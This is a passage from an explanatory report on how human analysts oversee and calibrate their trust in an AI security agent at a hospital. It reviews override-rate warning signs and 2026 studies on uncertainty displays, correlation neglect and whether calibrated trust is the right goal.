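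*Almost no rejections* are another warning sign, because an analyst can't catch more errors than the number of requests she rejects. If the agent gets 30 of 100 requests wrong and she rejects two, she has let through at least 28 errors. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it, but that depends on the error rate and the number of requests. If the agent makes 40 requests a month and is wrong 2 per cent of the time, even a perfect reviewer will have nothing to reject in about 45 per cent of months. Six months without a rejection would be far more suspicious, since the chance of the agent making no mistakes in that time is below 1 per cent.

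*Overrides from only a few people* can make a team look more careful than it is. Suppose four analysts handle 100 requests each and reject 40 in total, 36 of them by one analyst. The hospital should inspect the machines in those 36 cases. If 30 were healthy, those requests were wrong, and she is probably the only one checking. At the same error rate, her three colleagues would have received about 90 wrong requests and caught at most four. If only six were healthy, she is blocking many correct requests and may be the one who needs help.

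*Staff redoing the agent's work* shows up in the logs as repeated searches. Staff may distrust the agent, its reports may leave out the evidence, or the repetition may be a sensible check. If the repeated searches often turn up mistakes, the hospital should keep doing them and count the staff time they take as part of using the agent. If they rarely do, the hospital could attach the original evidence to each report, as the researchers in the university SOC did with screenshots.

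A sudden change in the override rate also deserves attention. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations*, describe a routine software installation that makes many computers look suspicious at once, and analysts start dismissing the alerts. An attacker could cause the same reaction by flooding the team with false alarms. They recommend checking whether the cause is faulty data, a change in the network or a deliberate attack before choosing a remedy, and restricting automation until replays of recent traffic show that the fix works. They haven't tested their proposed framework.

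If analysts approve requests too quickly because they have too many, telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help for long. Ghanem suggests letting the agent carry out reversible actions within set limits and having people check a sample thoroughly. He hypothesizes that this would catch more errors than having people approve every action at high volume. This approach would suit the billing office better than the ward.

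### Three attempts to improve calibration

Three studies from 2026 looked at ways to help people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, with modest results.

*Showing people the AI's limits.* *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 418 people in the UK rated 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction. The researchers compared people's trust with measures of the AI's performance.

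Only the warning about limits made a reliable difference. It changed ratings of individual predictions but had no clear effect on a longer questionnaire about trust in the system. The set of 15 cases that people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their case ratings matched the AI's performance, and the introduction explained only about 3 per cent more. Part of this difference arises because the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so even someone who always answered "70" would appear better calibrated on some sets.

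Calibration didn't improve with experience either, which isn't surprising, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. This suggests that a hospital should tell analysts what technicians found on each machine, instead of expecting analysts to learn from requests alone.

*Showing uncertainty in more detail.* In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. The other groups saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

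People who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the AI 73 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people who saw none. They agreed more often both when the AI was right (89 against 83 per cent) and when it was wrong (57 against 52 per cent), so they were no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. People who saw uncertainty for each step agreed no more often, but they opened fewer links and ran fewer searches to check the answers. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups.

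One possible reason is that the model was often confident when it was wrong. An agent with more accurate confidence might give people better cues. But a hospital shouldn't assume that a more detailed display leads to more careful checking, because here one version led to less.

If an analyst and an agent both flag a machine as suspicious because of the same log entry, the analyst may count that entry twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically. Suppose a person already has 90 per cent of the AI's evidence, doesn't notice the overlap and gives the AI's opinion full weight. The AI then makes her more accurate only if its evidence is at least 80 per cent as informative as her own. If she gives it half weight, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. Trusting a weak AI less than its evidence warrants can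 therefore limit the harm from double-counting.

The researchers applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered exam questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. AI help raised accuracy from 61 to 82 per cent, although people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The overlap was small, an estimated 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so there was little double-counting to correct.

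Kong and colleagues therefore simulated correcting people's trust. When a person and the AI disagreed, a rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question. This would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The people had an advantage over the rule because they could read the AI's reasoning and reject it if it was bad. Nobody has tried the rule on real people, and the suggestion to train AI on what people tend to miss is also untested.

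### Is trust the wrong target?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to making calibrated trust the general goal. They accept that it suits problems where people know the options and can establish the right answer, but argue that many real decisions aren't like this. In their example, an AI correctly tells a hiker that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the AI's answer but should have asked about something other than distance.

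Something similar could happen on a ward. At ten to six the agent correctly reports that a workstation is infected and asks to disconnect it. The analyst rightly believes the agent and approves the request, which leaves the nurses without prescriptions for the six o'clock round. She might have done better to print the charts first, or to block only the machine's outside connections, but she was offered only "approve" and "reject".

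Benk and Sokol argue that trusting an AI is a form of delegation, which is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also follow a rule, take a small step and see what happens, or rely on routine. They also argue that calibrating trust requires a fixed standard of correctness, but people's goals may change as they work through a decision, and the AI may cause that change. Finally, they argue that an AI could help at higher levels than the choice itself, by helping people select a strategy or work out what they want to achieve. Researchers miss these other strategies, changing goals and kinds of help if they only ask whether someone should have accepted a recommendation.

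One reply is that researchers can measure reliance without asking about trust. Raees and Papangelis favour this because a person may report high trust in a system that just agrees with them. Counting how often people approve right and wrong requests avoids that problem and would have exposed analyst E.

But this answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to know which requests were right. A technician can establish whether a machine was infected, but cannot look up whether it was right to disconnect it ten minutes before a medication round. Benk and Sokol also concede that the quality of a decision process is hard to judge, since people tend to judge by the outcome.

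The hospital can use reliance measures for the first question and a broader test for the second. That test could be a simulation in which analysts can choose actions the agent didn't propose, and nurses and security staff rate the result without knowing whether the agent was involved. The raters will sometimes disagree, and scoring will take longer. But an analyst who approves a correct request at the worst possible time would score poorly on this test, while her approval would count as a success on a reliance measure.
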